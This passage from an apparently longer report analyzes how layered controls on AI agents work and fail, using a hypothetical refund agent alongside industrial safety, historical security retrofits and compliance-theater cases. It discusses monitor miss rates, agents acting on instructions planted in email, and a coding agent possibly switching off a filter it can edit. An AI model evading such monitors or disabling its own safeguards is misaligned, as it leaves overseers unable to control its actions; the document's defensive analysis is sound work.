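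Companies do not always follow these rules well. In 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England was overfilled, and an explosion followed. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that companies had sent to the British safety regulator for similar tanks. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, and often one level gauge or controller appeared to serve several layers. One company listed gauge failure as a cause of overfilling, then claimed protection from alarms that relied on the same gauge. The reviewers worked from documents and did not inspect the sites, so some layers may have been more independent than the paperwork showed.

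### Counting the retailer's layers

The same rules apply to the retailer's gateway, reviewing model and human approver. The table assumes that each layer can stop the refund in question and that none should be credited with more than a factor of 10.

| What goes wrong | What the layers share | Layers that count | Largest total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakenly requests a $900 refund with no matching order | Nothing that affects this mistake | All three | 1,000 |
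| The same | One vendor's software runs both the gateway and the reviewing model | One of those two, and the approver | 100 |
| The same | The reviewing model and the agent use the same language model | The gateway and the approver | 100 |
| The same | The approver reads only the agent's summary | The gateway and the reviewing model | 100 |
| A thief steals an administrator's login | That login controls all three | None | 1 (no reduction) |

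The shared login is the most serious problem because anyone who steals it could raise the gateway's limit, switch off the reviewing model and approve the refund. But it might not matter at all when the agent simply makes a mistake. A company that counts its layers without specifying what might go wrong will therefore get a misleading answer.

Giving no credit to a reviewing model that shares the agent's language model is harsh, because the reviewer has different instructions, may be given different facts, and would probably catch some of the agent's mistakes. But analysts use simple rules partly to keep people from inventing a convenient number. The retailer could justify some credit by measuring how often the reviewer catches this agent's mistakes.

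A factor of 10 may also be too generous. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode reduced dangerous commands by a factor of 9.1 and testers reduced them by a factor of 1.16. Multiplying the two gives 10.5, but the actual combined reduction was 9.6. An approver who performed like the testers would earn almost no credit, even if the company's procedures required their approval.

The gateway's refund limit could justify claiming that it reduces risk by a factor of more than 10. A plant may claim more than 10 for a control system if it builds the system to the safety standard, and the closest equivalent is a gateway that meets Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. Such a claim is harder to defend for a reviewing model. For shutdown systems expected to reduce risk by a factor between 100 and 1,000, IEC's 2003 rules let a plant rely on a controller's record of past use only if, among other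 things, the controller used no artificial intelligence.

These numbers come from industries where most failures are not deliberate. A reviewing model can become easier to fool once someone has studied it, whereas a relief valve doesn't become more likely to stick. A credit the retailer has earned for catching mistakes is therefore weak evidence of protection against attacks.

### When a layer causes the harm

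A new layer can also cause new accidents. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which companies use to detect attacks on their computers. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, so the error crashed entire computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

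The CrowdStrike outage was caused by a faulty update, not an attacker. The program that checked updates before release had a bug and passed the faulty one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many computers by hand. The retailer's gateway could cause a similar outage on a smaller scale. If it blocks requests when it fails, one bad rule could stop every refund. If a vendor sends the same rule to all its customers, their refunds would stop too.

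A control can also give attackers a way in. LiteLLM is gateway software that companies use to route requests to different language models. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. These versions stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise, as far as its developers could tell, to Trivy, a security scanner used in their release process.

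LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure for the duration is probably better, because PyPI runs the index and publishes a timeline. The download count can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

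The danger is greatest for a gateway because it holds the payment key. Keeping the key there stops the agent from going around the gateway, but anyone who takes over the gateway also gets the key. The retailer can limit the loss by giving the gateway a key that can only issue refunds, up to a daily limit set by the payment provider.

Companies that used LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected, since it specified exactly which versions of its components to install. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. It recommends specifying exact versions and waiting a few days before installing new releases. Because a new release may fix a flaw that attackers are already using, PyPI also advises companies to let security fixes skip the delay.

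### The freedom that follows a control

People may also give an agent more freedom once they believe a control is watching it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had considered it too dangerous to let agents run with no permission checks. With auto mode, one of its engineers runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

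Giving an agent more freedom can cancel the benefit of a control. If auto mode misses 11 percent of dangerous actions, the company is no safer than with no control once the agent attempts about nine times as many as it would without the control. Auto mode's advantage over approvals by people who perform like Anthropic's testers disappears at about eight times as many.

Much of the ninefold increase in time between interruptions comes from removing prompts, so it does not mean that agents attempt nine times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. If dangerous attempts rose by the same 25 percent, auto mode would let through about 14 for every 100 attempted before, far fewer than the 86 that the testers would have approved. This comparison does not account for changes in the kind of work, and one overnight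 task with access to a production database could add more risk than many small edits.

Some users do remain cautious. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Gusto also sends its agents' tool requests through a separate proxy with tightly limited permissions. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most.

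### What imperfect layers still do

Defenders of layered controls can reply that safeguards don't have to be independent to be useful. Knight and Leveson's counts support this. On average, one of their programs failed on about 702 tests in a million, and two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13. Joint failures were about 36 times as frequent as independence predicts, but still only about 1/54 as frequent as failures of a single program. For a company that would otherwise have one layer, a second can be a large improvement even when the promised failure rate is far too low.

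A weak layer can also catch an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a reviewer notices only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, but the company stops the agent the first time the reviewer notices one. The chance of stopping the agent within ten attempts is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77 percent. This assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of noticing each attempt, regardless of whether they missed earlier ones. If the agent repeats one action that the reviewer always misses, more attempts don't make it more likely to be caught.

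Detection is also useful after harm has started. PyPI did not prevent the malicious LiteLLM releases, but users began reporting them after 79 minutes, and PyPI then stopped further downloads. Process engineers treat measures that limit harm as a separate kind of layer. Marszal explains in the Kenexis podcast that a water spray reduces the consequences of a fire but does not prevent it.

Measures that limit damage are less likely to share a reviewer's blind spots because they do not have to recognize a bad action. Examples are a daily cap at the payment provider and a one-day hold on large refunds, during which an employee can cancel any that look wrong. If the retailer already has one reviewing model, either measure would probably protect it better than a second model reading the same request.

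## What do earlier security retrofits show?

The published tests of controls on AI agents cover weeks or months. For about fifty years, companies have been adding protection to other computer systems already in use. That has given attackers time to study some of the additions and manufacturers time to change the underlying systems. Access control for IBM mainframes is the longest-running example.

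### Access control for IBM mainframes

In the early 1970s, a company with an IBM mainframe had few ways to keep one employee out of another's files. According to slides by Schrager, the main author of a later security product, the only protection was a password on individual files. If a job ran unattended, the user had to write the password on paper and give it to the computer's operator, who supplied it when the job ran.

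In 1976 IBM released RACF (Resource Access Control Facility), an addition to its MVS operating system. Schrager and two partners founded SKK to sell a rival, ACF2, and a third product, Top Secret, followed. These products identified each user and checked a set of rules before letting that user open a file.

SKK did this without rewriting MVS. The *ACF2 Auditor's Guide* (1985) describes intercepts that SKK placed in parts of MVS and in other programs that ran on it. When a user asked for a file, an intercept passed the request to ACF2, which checked the rules before MVS carried it out. SKK's *Major Components of an ACF2 Protected System* (1984) lists the points ACF2 covered, including logins and attempts to open, rename or delete files. ACF2 also added two supervisor calls, which ordinary programs use to ask the operating system to do something for them.

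This design was workable because the mainframe's hardware made ordinary programs go through the operating system to reach a file. But some programs ran with special privileges and could get around every check. *Trusted Computer Systems* (Turn, 1981), a RAND study for the US Defense Department, concluded that unauthorized users could secretly disable or bypass the access controls of any conventional operating system.

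RACF also had a coverage problem at first. In TechChannel's *Barry Schrager Looks at the State of Mainframes*, Schrager calls the early product "a complete failure" and says IBM reworked it in the 1980s, adding protection by default and rules that could cover many files at once. Schrager was a competitor, so his verdict may be harsh, but protection by default matters because without it, a file stays open if nobody remembers to register it.

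### What the government ratings required

In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. The lowest class that offered any protection was C1, in which users could restrict access to their files. C2 added individual accountability, logs and the clearing of old data from storage before reuse. B1 added labels such as "secret" and "top secret", with rules that a file's owner could not waive. Classes B2, B3 and A1 set increasingly strict requirements for how the manufacturer designed the system.

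Officials had expected the mainframe products to reach C2. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that a 1982 draft gave them as examples of that class. In 1984 ACF2 received C2, but RACF received only C1. The surviving documents do not give the reason. Discussions at the time centered on deleted data, which could reappear in a new file. IBM's engineers thought clearing the storage would slow the computer too much, but ACF2 cleared it and still sold well.

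RACF eventually reached B1 as part of a larger system. The National Computer Security Center, the government body that carried out the evaluations, gave that rating to seven IBM products working together, including RACF release 1.9 (*Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA*, 1990). It did not rate RACF alone this time, and its *Trusted Product Evaluation* (1988) had already ruled out specific ratings for add-ons.

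The evaluators described label checks in many places besides the opening of files, though they did not count how much of the operating system IBM had changed. The system had to withhold a message if its label was higher than the security level at which the recipient had logged in. The printing software had to put the right label on every page, in a margin that users' text could not reach. Otherwise, data labeled "secret" would have lost its protection as soon as someone mailed or printed it.

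RACF also depended on the rest of the system to call it for decisions. The file manager, for example, had to call RACF before opening a file. IBM could arrange this because it wrote all seven products. Even so, the evaluators found the combination "particularly complex and, in some ways, obscure", partly because IBM had added products such as RACF to a system that originally processed jobs in batches. Evaluators generally regarded B1 as the highest class a system could reach if its security was an afterthought.

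The rating was also hard to keep. IBM sent out fixes about every six weeks, and a customer who installed one the evaluators had not examined no longer had an evaluated system. Keeping the rating could therefore mean going without a fix.

The B1 team ran IBM's test cases and confirmed that the security features worked as the criteria required, but none of these ratings measured how many attacks a product stopped. Lipner writes that when independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He is describing commercial products in general, so this does not show that RACF or ACF2 failed. Both remain in use, which is good evidence that companies found them worth having but weaker evidence of how well they resist a determined attacker.

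### Karger and Schell's case for designing security in

Multics, a time-sharing system, had a better start because its designers treated security as a basic goal. The US Air Force wanted to use it for secret and top-secret data at once. In *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), Paul Karger and Roger Schell reported that they had broken into it by exploiting flaws in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures.

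Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure enough for users without clearances, but that its design was much better than those of other systems of the time. The Air Force could use it where everyone had at least a Secret clearance, and developers could use it as the base for a more secure system. They would need to reorganize it around a small, verifiable core of the kind Anderson had recommended. Repairing the known flaws would not be enough, because nobody could show that there were no others.

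Other break-in teams had a similar experience with repairs. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that customers wanted vendors to patch the flaws the teams found. The repaired systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches generally introduced new vulnerabilities.

Multics later provided evidence for part of the argument. Honeywell, which made it, added security labels to the version it supplied to the Air Force, and that version reached B2, one class above IBM's system. The labels were also added to an existing product, but one whose structure already separated users and limited privileges. However, Karger and Schell's verifiable core was never finished. Lipner reports that its funding collapsed in 1976.

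High-security systems also sold poorly. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had earned a security rating of B2 or higher. That year Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, canceled its high-security system because the market was too small. Customers who already depended on MVS could buy an add-on such as RACF or ACF2 and keep their programs. Karger and Schell may have been right about which approach gave more security, but for most companies the only alternative to an add-on was to leave their systems as they were.

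### EMET and old Windows programs

Many attacks on Windows programs used buffer overflows, which Multics largely avoided through its programming language and hardware. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than a program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites other memory. The attacker can then make the program run instructions they choose.

Microsoft released EMET, the Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit, in 2009 to make attacks on Windows programs harder. It loaded extra code into each program that an administrator selected. This required no changes to the program's source code, so a company could protect an old accounting program even if the program's maker had gone out of business. EMET could force Windows to place parts of the program at unpredictable addresses, refuse to run instructions from areas meant for data, and check certain sensitive calls for signs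 of an attack.

EMET recognized some common methods of taking over a program, whatever the attacker planned to do next. It did not check whether a document or a payment was genuine. This narrow purpose let it stop attacks on previously unknown flaws. When attackers exploited a new flaw in Internet Explorer in April 2014, Microsoft recommended EMET as protection until it could release a fix. In an espionage campaign earlier that year, the attackers' code checked for EMET and stopped if it was present.

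Those cases show a real benefit but don't provide a catch rate. Attackers who avoided computers with EMET may only have wanted to keep their method secret. Other attackers learned to defeat it. In 2016, researchers at the security company FireEye found that EMET contained a routine for removing its own protections, which an attacker with a foothold in a program could call. Microsoft fixed this flaw, but EMET still ran inside the programs it protected, so it could not fully meet Anderson's condition that a checkpoint be tamper-proof.

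In November 2016 Microsoft announced in *Moving Beyond EMET* that it would end support for EMET on July 31, 2018, eighteen months later than planned. It said that EMET made computers slower and less reliable because it interfered with parts of Windows in ways their designers had not intended. Microsoft advised customers to upgrade to Windows 10, which it said had better protection built in.

Will Dormann of CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed that month in *Windows 10 Cannot Protect Insecure Applications Like EMET Can*. He listed the protections that EMET could apply to an individual program and found that Windows 10 alone did not offer most of them for programs that had not been built to use them. A program on the older Windows 7 with EMET could have more of these protections than the same program on Windows 10 without EMET.

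Microsoft was probably right that building protection into the operating system was the better long-term design, but Dormann correctly identified what customers would lose at the time. In October 2017 Microsoft added many of EMET's controls for individual programs to Windows 10, in a feature called Exploit Protection. This was before support for EMET ended, but about a year after Microsoft had told customers that Windows 10 made EMET unnecessary.

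In November 2017, Dormann also found that on newer versions of Windows, a setting meant to place every program at an unpredictable address put some of them at the same address each time. Microsoft replied that the feature worked as designed, but acknowledged a fault in the settings screen that kept administrators from turning on a second feature it needed. An administrator could therefore have turned on the setting, believing it worked, and gotten little protection from it.

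### Devices on industrial control links

Utilities such as power companies use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems to read distant sensors and operate switches and valves. Many older systems exchange short messages over slow serial lines without checking who sent them. Tsang and Smith (2008) note in *YASIR* that this equipment can last 20 to 50 years and that replacing it all at once would cost too much.

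YASIR (Yet Another SecurIty Retrofit) is a pair of modules. A utility puts one on the line beside the sending device and the other beside the receiving device, and leaves both devices as they are. The first module adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The second uses the code to check that the message came from the first module, that nobody altered it, and that it is not a copy of an old message. The modules can also encrypt the message.

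The difficulty was speed. At 9,600 baud, a common rate on these lines, one byte takes about a millisecond to send. If each module waited for a whole message before passing it on, the pair would add about 40 milliseconds to a 20-byte message and about half a second to a 250-byte one. Some equipment needs answers within a fifth of a second.

YASIR's receiving module passes a message to the old device while the message is still arriving. If the code is wrong, the module corrupts the message's checksum or cuts the message short. The old device then discards it, as it would a message damaged by electrical noise. This adds a delay of at most 18 byte times, however long the message is. That is about 19 milliseconds at 9,600 baud and less than 2 at 115,200.

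An earlier device from the American Gas Association had a mode that was nearly as quick, with a delay of 32 byte times, but Tsang and Smith calculated that it would accept at least one forged message in 65,536. An attacker who filled a 9,600-baud line with forged 20-byte messages could send about 48 a second, so one would get through roughly every 23 minutes. YASIR has 80-bit security, meaning an attacker's best method is to search about 2⁸⁰ possibilities, which would take hundreds of trillions of years at the same rate.

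This is a guarantee in the sense used for the retailer's gateway, and it has similar assumptions. The attacker must not have the key or be able to tamper with the modules or the devices. Messages must also end in a checksum or include their own length, because YASIR relies on the old device to reject bad ones. Most SCADA protocols meet that condition. But YASIR does not check whether a command is sensible, so if an attacker takes over the control center's computer and orders a valve to open, the first module adds a valid code and the second lets the command through.

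Tsang and Smith built a prototype, and later work made the design faster. *Predictive YASIR* (Solomakhin, 2010) describes a version that guesses the rest of a message from earlier traffic and begins sending before the whole message has arrived. It reduced delay by about 15.5 percent compared with the fastest earlier method. *High Security with Low Latency in Legacy SCADA Systems* (Solomakhin, Tsang and Smith) reports a test of this version in a simulation. The cryptographic argument does not depend on field trials, but a utility would need them to learn how often the modules break down or block genuine commands.

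### Spending before and after a failure

The first three cases concern particular products. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson asked more broadly whether it matters if an organization invests in security before or after a failure. They compared US health organizations using a hazard model, a statistical method that relates an organization's characteristics to how soon it suffers a security failure.

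Organizations that invested in security before a failure had fewer later failures than those that invested after one, and they got more protection for their money. The advantage was smaller when they invested under outside pressure, such as a legal requirement. Kwon and Johnson suggest that organizations learn more from investments they choose to make.

The study mainly compares early and late additions of security controls. A "proactive" control is not necessarily built in, because an organization that buys encryption before any breach may still be adding it to an old records system. The study therefore supports adding a gateway before the refund agent causes a loss, but it provides little evidence on whether the retailer should rebuild the agent.

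The late investors may also have been different from the start. By definition they had already suffered a failure, perhaps because they had weaker staff, older equipment or more valuable data. Any of these could lead to another failure whatever they bought. Researchers can adjust statistically for the differences they measure, but some differences are hard to measure.

### The conditions for success

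The table compares the cases on four conditions that seem to have affected how well a retrofit worked. It lists the early mainframe products separately from the B1 system because the B1 system had a much harder task.

| Retrofit | Single chokepoint? | Narrow function? | Freedom to change the base system? | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF2 and early RACF | Partly; privileged programs could go around it | Yes; who may use which file | Some for SKK, full for IBM | C2 and C1 ratings, based on features |
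| RACF 1.9 with MVS/ESA | Partly, for the same reason | No; labels had to follow data through the system | Full | B1 rating, based on features and tests of them |
| EMET | No; it ran inside each selected program | Yes; a few methods of attack | Full for Windows, little for other companies' programs | Individual attacks stopped, and published ways around it |
| YASIR | Yes; all messages used one line | Yes; sender, content and freshness | None | A limit on delay and an 80-bit security level |
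| Health organizations' investments | No | No | Varied | Fewer failures after early investment |

YASIR offers the strongest guarantee, even though it had to leave the base system unchanged. This was possible because everything its rule depended on traveled along one line. IBM needed far more freedom to change the base system for its B1 system, because its rule depended on where data went inside the computer. Based on only these cases, the most likely explanation is that a company can leave the base system unchanged if one checkpoint receives everything the rule depends on, and otherwise has to change each component that handles the missing information.

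EINSTEIN, the government's system for inspecting internet traffic, fits this explanation. It was meant to have a chokepoint, but agencies sent some traffic by other routes.

### From old systems to AI agents

An AI agent's behavior is more open-ended than a serial line's, but mainframe users could also write programs that nobody at IBM had foreseen. ACF2 checked requests for files, which did not require predicting what a program would calculate. Similarly, the retailer does not have to predict how its agent will reason about a claim if every refund requires a key that only the gateway holds.

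This works for the refund agent because money leaves through one payment system. A coding agent might hold keys to a code repository, a cloud provider and several databases. Putting all the keys behind one gateway creates a chokepoint but does not narrow the function.

The retailer can also copy YASIR's use of a feature that the old equipment already had, for example by setting a refund limit at the payment provider. SCADA devices may stay the same for decades, but a company may replace an agent's model or add tools several times a year. The refund limit outlasts these changes, and the payment provider's rules change much less often.

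YASIR's weakness also applies to AI agents. A signature on each refund request could prove which agent sent it, but an agent following instructions planted in an email would sign a fraudulent request like any other.

Enforcing rules about information is closer to IBM's experience with labels. To keep one customer's record from reaching another customer, the retailer would need to label the text when the agent reads it and make the agent's notes, summaries and email tool preserve that label. CaMeL does this by replacing the agent's working loop. A company that bought its agent from a vendor is in SKK's position rather than IBM's, and can intercept requests only at the points it can reach.

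EMET is the closest parallel for safeguards that run inside the agent's own software, such as a filter installed as a plugin. These safeguards can be useful, especially against common attacks, but an attacker who gains control of the software may be able to switch them off. A coding agent with permission to edit its own settings might switch them off even without an attacker. The retailer should run such a filter under a separate account that the agent cannot change.

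Agent vendors may also tell customers, as Microsoft did, that a new version makes an added control unnecessary. The retailer could follow Dormann's method and list each thing the added control does, then test whether the new version does the same for the retailer's own agent. It can keep the added control alongside the new version until it has finished those tests.

### Which retrofits leave evidence behind

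These cases are a biased sample of retrofits. Companies have added many security products to old systems and later dropped them, and few published their reasons. RACF and ACF2 are easy to study because they survived and because their makers submitted them for government evaluation. If the maker of a weak product never applied for evaluation, there is no rating to compare with theirs.

Counting surviving products can also mislead in the other direction, by making retrofits look better than designed-in security for reasons that have little to do with attacks. Multics reached a higher security class than MVS with RACF but went out of use. Companies kept MVS because their business programs ran on it, so its security add-ons lasted too.

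Research has its own selection effects. Tsang and Smith chose a problem that suited a retrofit, and journals and conferences publish more designs that work than designs that don't. EMET's weaknesses are well known partly because it was popular enough for researchers to attack. A less familiar tool may have no published flaws only because fewer people have looked for them. A legal mandate removes some of this selection because even reluctant companies must install the control, as US railroads had to with automatic train braking.

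These cases also cannot show how often retrofits succeed, since nobody knows how many companies tried. They are better evidence of why retrofits succeed or fail. FireEye's work shows how an attacker could remove a protection that ran inside the program it protected, and the B1 evaluation shows which components had to handle labels. Companies that use AI agents can still collect the missing figures if they start now. The retailer, for example, could record the date it adds each control, its losses before and after, and its reason for removing any control.

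## When do controls become compliance theater?

Critics use the term "compliance theater" for controls that satisfy an auditor but do not reduce harm. A company can pass an audit without ever measuring whether its controls reduce its losses. Compliance theater is hard to prove because a control that does nothing can leave the same paperwork as one that works.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "compliance theater" comes from "security theater", which Popik, in *Security Theater*, traces to a 2003 book by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, uses the term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. His examples include office guards who look at photo IDs and the National Guard soldiers who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks. In 2007 the head of the Transportation Security Administration,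 which screens US air passengers, applied the term to the agency's own ban on cigarette lighters.

Schneier's audience is a frightened public, while compliance theater has a smaller one, such as an auditor, a regulator or a large customer. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing can become a ritual. He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organization's system of controls instead of the work those controls are supposed to govern, and that organizations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. At the retailer, an auditor might confirm that a refund procedure exists, has an owner and was reviewed on time, without looking at any refunds.

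Courts may also give an employer credit for having a grievance procedure, whether or not it helps anyone who uses it. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied how employers' internal structures influence judges in discrimination cases. They found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies become symbols of compliance, first inside organizations and then in judges' understanding of what the law requires. The same could happen with AI agents if gateways and approval steps become customary before anyone has measured what they prevent.

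A control can only be called theater with respect to a particular harm. It is theater if a checker accepts it as protection against that harm but it makes little or no difference to how often the harm happens or how much damage it does. The retailer's $500 cap is real protection against a $5,000 refund, but it would be theater if the retailer offered it as protection against false claims for $90. A reviewing model with a 17 percent miss rate isn't theater if the company reports that rate honestly. A control can be theater even if nobody intends to deceive, and a company that forges its logs is doing something worse.

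### How a sensible rule turns into paperwork

Suppose a regulator wants companies to stop their agents from paying wrongful refunds.

1. The regulator can't easily write that down as a testable duty, so the rule names an artifact: an employee must approve every refund above $100.
2. The retailer supplies the artifact in its cheapest form, an "approve" button on the support team's screen.
3. An auditor picks 40 refunds above $100 and finds an approval record for each one.
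4. Nobody finds out how many of the approved refunds were wrongful, because neither the rule nor the audit asks.

The audit result contains no information about what share of wrongful requests the employees catch. The auditor would get 40 out of 40 whether they caught 90 percent, caught 13.6 percent like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, or never read the requests at all.

The arrangement also discourages companies from finding out whether their approval step works. If the retailer pays for a proper test and learns that its approvers miss most false claims, it has an embarrassing document in its files, while a competitor that never ran a test has no such document and lower costs. The approval step can fail to protect anyone even when everyone involved is honest and does the job as written.

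### What went wrong with pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how this kind of checking fails and how to repair it comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996 the state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on the private firms that did many of these audits.

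The system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The state pollution board could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and it could close a plant that filed no report.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

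The experiment covered 473 plants, of which the researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system. It changed four things at those plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
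- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The table compares the two sets of readings for particles in boiler smoke at those plants.

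| Old system, particles in boiler smoke | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Auditors even reported some very clean plants as barely compliant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

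The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly five in every hundred readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so better auditors do not seem to explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at those under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarged the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

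The share of readings within the legal limit was 57 percent under the old system and about three points higher under the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. They had good reason to cut emissions, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, compared with under 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over. A regulator who tracked only the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform achieved almost nothing.

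The researchers introduced the changes together and could not separate their effects, so the experiment does not prove that companies should stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped on its own, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. If the retailer hired an auditor through a neutral third party but nobody repeated any of the auditor's work, the retailer would have little reason from this experiment to expect the same improvement.

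A second engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney, and a second auditor can recheck whether a particular refund was wrongful. But the claim that "the agent has appropriate human oversight" doesn't specify anything a second auditor could measure.

### What covert tests found at airports

Airport screening is a control almost everyone has seen, and in 2015 the US government tested it in secret. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that Homeland Security testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Officials confirmed that figure of 67 out of 70 to a second outlet, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives,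 weapons* (2015).

The number comes from officials because the government classifies the results. John Roth, the department's inspector general, whose office ran the tests, could discuss them publicly only in general terms. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress that November, Roth (2015) called the results "disappointing and troubling" and blamed technology, procedures and human error. He also said the testers had found "layers of security simply missing". Roth testified that the tests covered eight airports, a more reliable figure than the dozens ABC and CNN reported.

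In 2013 the TSA's administrator played down earlier failures by telling Congress that the testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That defense doesn't apply to the 2015 tests, which Roth said ordinary auditors had carried out without special knowledge or training.

If the reported figures are right, screeners caught 3 of 70 items, or about 4 percent. This is strong evidence that the checkpoints were poor at finding hidden weapons, but it does not measure a real attacker's chance of success. The checkpoints may deter some attackers, and police may arrest others before they reach the airport. Roth did not want to abolish the checkpoints. He pointed out that intelligence agencies had not known about 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers, so screening had no easy substitute.

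His testimony also shows that spending is a poor measure of protection. Tests in 2014 found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009, although the TSA had invested more than $550 million in the meantime. A program that trained officers to spot suspicious behavior cost about $878 million over six years, but GAO analyzed more than 400 studies and concluded that the behavioral signs might not identify dangerous people.

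Roth found that the TSA had allowed randomly chosen passengers into its faster lanes without assessing their risk. It intended other layers of security to make up for this, but those layers were often absent. The retailer would make the same mistake if it dropped human approval for refunds because it had a reviewing model, but never checked that the refunds were reaching that model.

### The accusations against Delve

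Software companies often reassure customers with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the company's security controls. Delve sells a platform that helps companies obtain these reports. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve of selling fake compliance. In *Delve*, DeepDelver claims to work for one of the company's clients and to have seen audit reports that the company had exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

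IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarizes the main charges. DeepDelver alleges that audit conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended, and that reports rated controls as effective when evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, describes an analysis of the leaked files that found the same template text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports.

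Delve denies the accusations. It says it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says that what DeepDelver calls pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

At the end of March, IANS Research still described the charges as allegations. Hundreds of companies' reports were in doubt, and nobody had established who was right. Captain Compliance reports that Delve later left Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it, but the split may have happened for reasons unrelated to the charges.

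Matching text proves little, since auditors reuse standard wording and Delve's explanation would account for it. The charge about timing is more serious, because nobody can honestly record a test's result before running the test. Investigators could check it by comparing the dates of the draft conclusions and the clients' evidence. If the charge proved true, Delve's point about who signs the reports would mean that the auditors shared the blame, but the reports would still be worthless.

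Even an honest SOC 2 report might show only that the retailer's reviewing model ran all year. A customer could mistake that for evidence that the model had stopped wrongful refunds.

### What weak controls are good for

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some security theater, using the example of a hospital that put electronic bracelets on newborns to prevent abduction. A US baby's risk of abduction was about 1 in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very little. But many parents worry more than the risk justifies, and Schneier thought a cheap device that calmed them was worth having. He added that the bracelets could help a hospital in court if a baby disappeared.

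This defense works when people are safer than they feel. Managers who use AI agents may be less safe than they feel if they respond to a new control by giving the agent more freedom. An approval step that reassures them without catching anything could then increase the retailer's losses. The step might still help the retailer in court, as Edelman's research would suggest, but that wouldn't help anyone the agent has harmed.

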